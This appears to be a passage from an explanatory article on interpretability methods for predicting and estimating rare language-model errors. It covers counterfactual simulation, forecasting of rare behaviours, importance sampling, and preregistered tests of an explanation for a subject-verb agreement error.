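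Their best method, counterfactual simulation, starts from a mechanism identified in earlier work. In the sentences about John and Mary, the model represents which of the two positions holds the right name. The researchers patch that representation from a new prompt into several prompts that the model answers correctly. If the outputs change as expected from the mechanism, they conclude that the model has probably processed the new prompt correctly.

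Each method's score is how often it ranked a correct answer above a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Changing the language of the names in these sentences reduced the model's accuracy from 98% to 83%. Counterfactual simulation scored 0.997, compared with 0.767 for the model's own confidence and 0.607 for a probe on the last token of the prompt. It was the best method in 8 of 10 such tests.

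It did less well where researchers knew only part of the mechanism. On multiple-choice questions from many subjects with a distracting passage added, it scored 0.81, only slightly above confidence at 0.77. In a test of instruction following with longer outputs, it scored 0.86, below confidence at 0.93.

These results and the circuit results can both be right. Counterfactual simulation checks the value of one meaningful variable, which different connections might compute in different templates. An explanation such as "the model treats the nearby noun as the subject" could therefore hold for more prompts than a list of heads and connections would.

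But predicting a rare anomaly is harder. The model was wrong on between 4% and 45% of the changed prompts, and the researchers balanced right and wrong answers in their tests. Suppose a method catches 99% of anomalies and wrongly flags only 1% of ordinary prompts. Among a million prompts with 10 anomalies, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. The researchers' method also predicts only whether an answer is wrong, not which wrong token the model will produce.

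### Finding more cases

The most obvious way to get more cases is to change the nouns, names or numbers in the known prompt and keep every version that still produces the surprising token. This may give hundreds of cases within an hour, but they all come from one small region of the possible prompts. If the explanation holds in all 300 of these cases, the 1% bound applies to variants of that prompt, not to the behaviour as users encounter it.

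When searching more widely for the behaviour, it helps to measure how close each prompt comes to producing it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a prompt produces a behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability. For a single surprising token, this is the token's probability, which can be computed in one run of the model. A prompt that gives "is" a 3% probability is a near miss that random sampling would usually overlook.

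Jones and colleagues use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest ones in a much larger set of prompts. If $Q(n)$ is the probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, they assume that for large $n$

$$-\log Q(n) \approx c\,n^{-k}$$

where $c$ and $k$ are constants that they fit to the ten highest values. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a probability above 0.034% and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.25%. The negative logarithms are about 8 and 6, so each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies them by 0.75. The next values are 4.5 and 3.4, which means that one prompt in 10,000 should exceed 1.1% and one in 100,000 should exceed about 3.4%.

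In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true maximum 86% of the time. Forecasting helps judge how common a behaviour might become, but it produces no new cases. It also assumes that the later prompts come from the same source as the tested ones, and because it relies on ten values, it is sensitive to which prompts happened to be tested. The near misses are worth patching, though they could have a different cause from the prompts that produce the behaviour.

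Other methods steer the search towards rare cases and keep track of how much they have steered it. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, split one rare event into a sequence of more common ones. For the cabinet error, the stages could be rising values of the logit difference. If a tenth of prompts exceed −6, a tenth of those exceed −4, and three more stages each keep a tenth until the difference passes zero, the rate is

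$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.00001$$

or 1 in 100,000. At each stage, the method keeps the best prompts and makes small random changes to them, accepting only versions that still meet the current threshold. Eshra and colleagues used it to find prompts that cause extremely long or repetitive responses, in some cases with as few as 200 evaluations. Ordinary red teaming, a deliberate search for prompts that make a model fail, can also find such cases, but it loses the information about how often they occur.

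The rate applies only to the chosen distribution of prompts. Here, the researchers convert random vectors into the nearest tokens, so the prompts look little like messages from users. They therefore present their results as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as estimates of how often people will see the behaviour.

A different method applies when the prompt is fixed and the rarity comes from random sampling. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) take a completion, cut it at some point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result by a rule that favors the rare property. They then correct for this bias by weighting the completions, so one that the procedure makes 1,000 times as likely as usual counts as one thousandth of a normal sample. They tested this on an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's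 stories, looking for stories that were unusually hard to read.

This could help with a long transcript in which an early word choice leads to a later anomaly. But successive samples often share their opening, so 100 of them may contain only a few independent ways of reaching the anomaly. Using the table of upper bounds as if all 100 were independent would greatly overstate the evidence.

A third approach estimates how often a particular token will be the model's top prediction. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two ways to do this. One searches for prompts that trigger the token, and the other extrapolates from the model's activations on ordinary prompts. Searching worked better in the small models they tested, and both methods beat random sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar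 and Liu, 2026) looks at tokens with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. For the rarest ones, the search often found no triggering prompt and returned an estimate of zero.

The older activation method splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different activations, so 1,000 real activations give a million combinations. It tends to overestimate very rare events because the two parts are not fully independent. Parulekar and Liu instead move through activation space in stages, much as Eshra and colleagues do with prompts. Their estimates were less biased than the older method's in one-layer and four-layer models, and about as accurate in a two-layer model. But neither activation method supplies a prompt. There may be no text that creates an activation found this way, so the activation can help estimate how often the surprising token occurs but can't serve as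 another case to explain.

### Predicting new cases in advance

New cases, whatever their source, are a fair test only if the researcher writes down the predictions first. The predictions should cover which prompts will trigger the anomaly, which similar prompts won't, and which intervention will remove it. They are most useful where a rival explanation implies a different result.

For the cabinet error, one rival is that the model has memorised the common phrase "the cabinet is". This also explains why "cabinets" prevents the error, so the original pair of prompts can't rule it out. New prompts can:

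| New prompt | If a nearby singular noun is the cause | If the memorised phrase is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The photos of the cabinet | Error | Error |
| The keys to the kiosk | Error | No error |
| The keys to the kiosks | No error | No error |
| The keys to the cabinet usually | Error | No error |

Suppose the researcher writes 40 new prompts that should trigger the error if the explanation is right, and 40 matched prompts that shouldn't. The model makes the error on 30 of the first group and 1 of the second. If the error occurs on 1 in 100,000 ordinary prompts, it is 75,000 times as common in the first group. This is strong evidence that the explanation describes conditions that produce the error, although the ten prompts in the first group that didn't trigger it show that some condition is missing.

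The intervention needs its own prediction. For example, setting the "singular noun nearby" feature to its value from the plural version should remove at least 80% of the errors, while an equally large change to an unrelated feature should remove fewer than 10%. If the intervention removes 27 of the 30 errors, it meets the 80% threshold, but the upper bound on its failure rate is about 24%, so its true success rate could still be below 80%.

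The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), by Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, applies a similar test to explanations of mathematical reasoning. Entrants predict whether a model that answers a problem correctly will also answer altered versions correctly, partly from its internal states. The final test uses 30 private problems. In early trials on other problems, a simple probe was right 58% of the time and a method based on the model's uncertainty 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. The results varied by 7 to 10 percentage points between trials, so the probe's advantage over guessing is doubtful.

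Prompts that the researcher writes can't show what share of naturally occurring errors the explanation covers. Estimating that share takes natural cases, and it is best to set most of them aside for testing from the start. With ten cases, a researcher could develop the explanation on one and test it on the other nine. If it holds in all nine, the upper bound on its failure rate is 28%, only slightly higher than the 26% that ten test cases would give. If it fails on two and the researcher revises it to fit them, those nine cases can no longer test the new version. If the error occurs once in 100,000 samples, finding nine new cases would take about 900,000 more samples.
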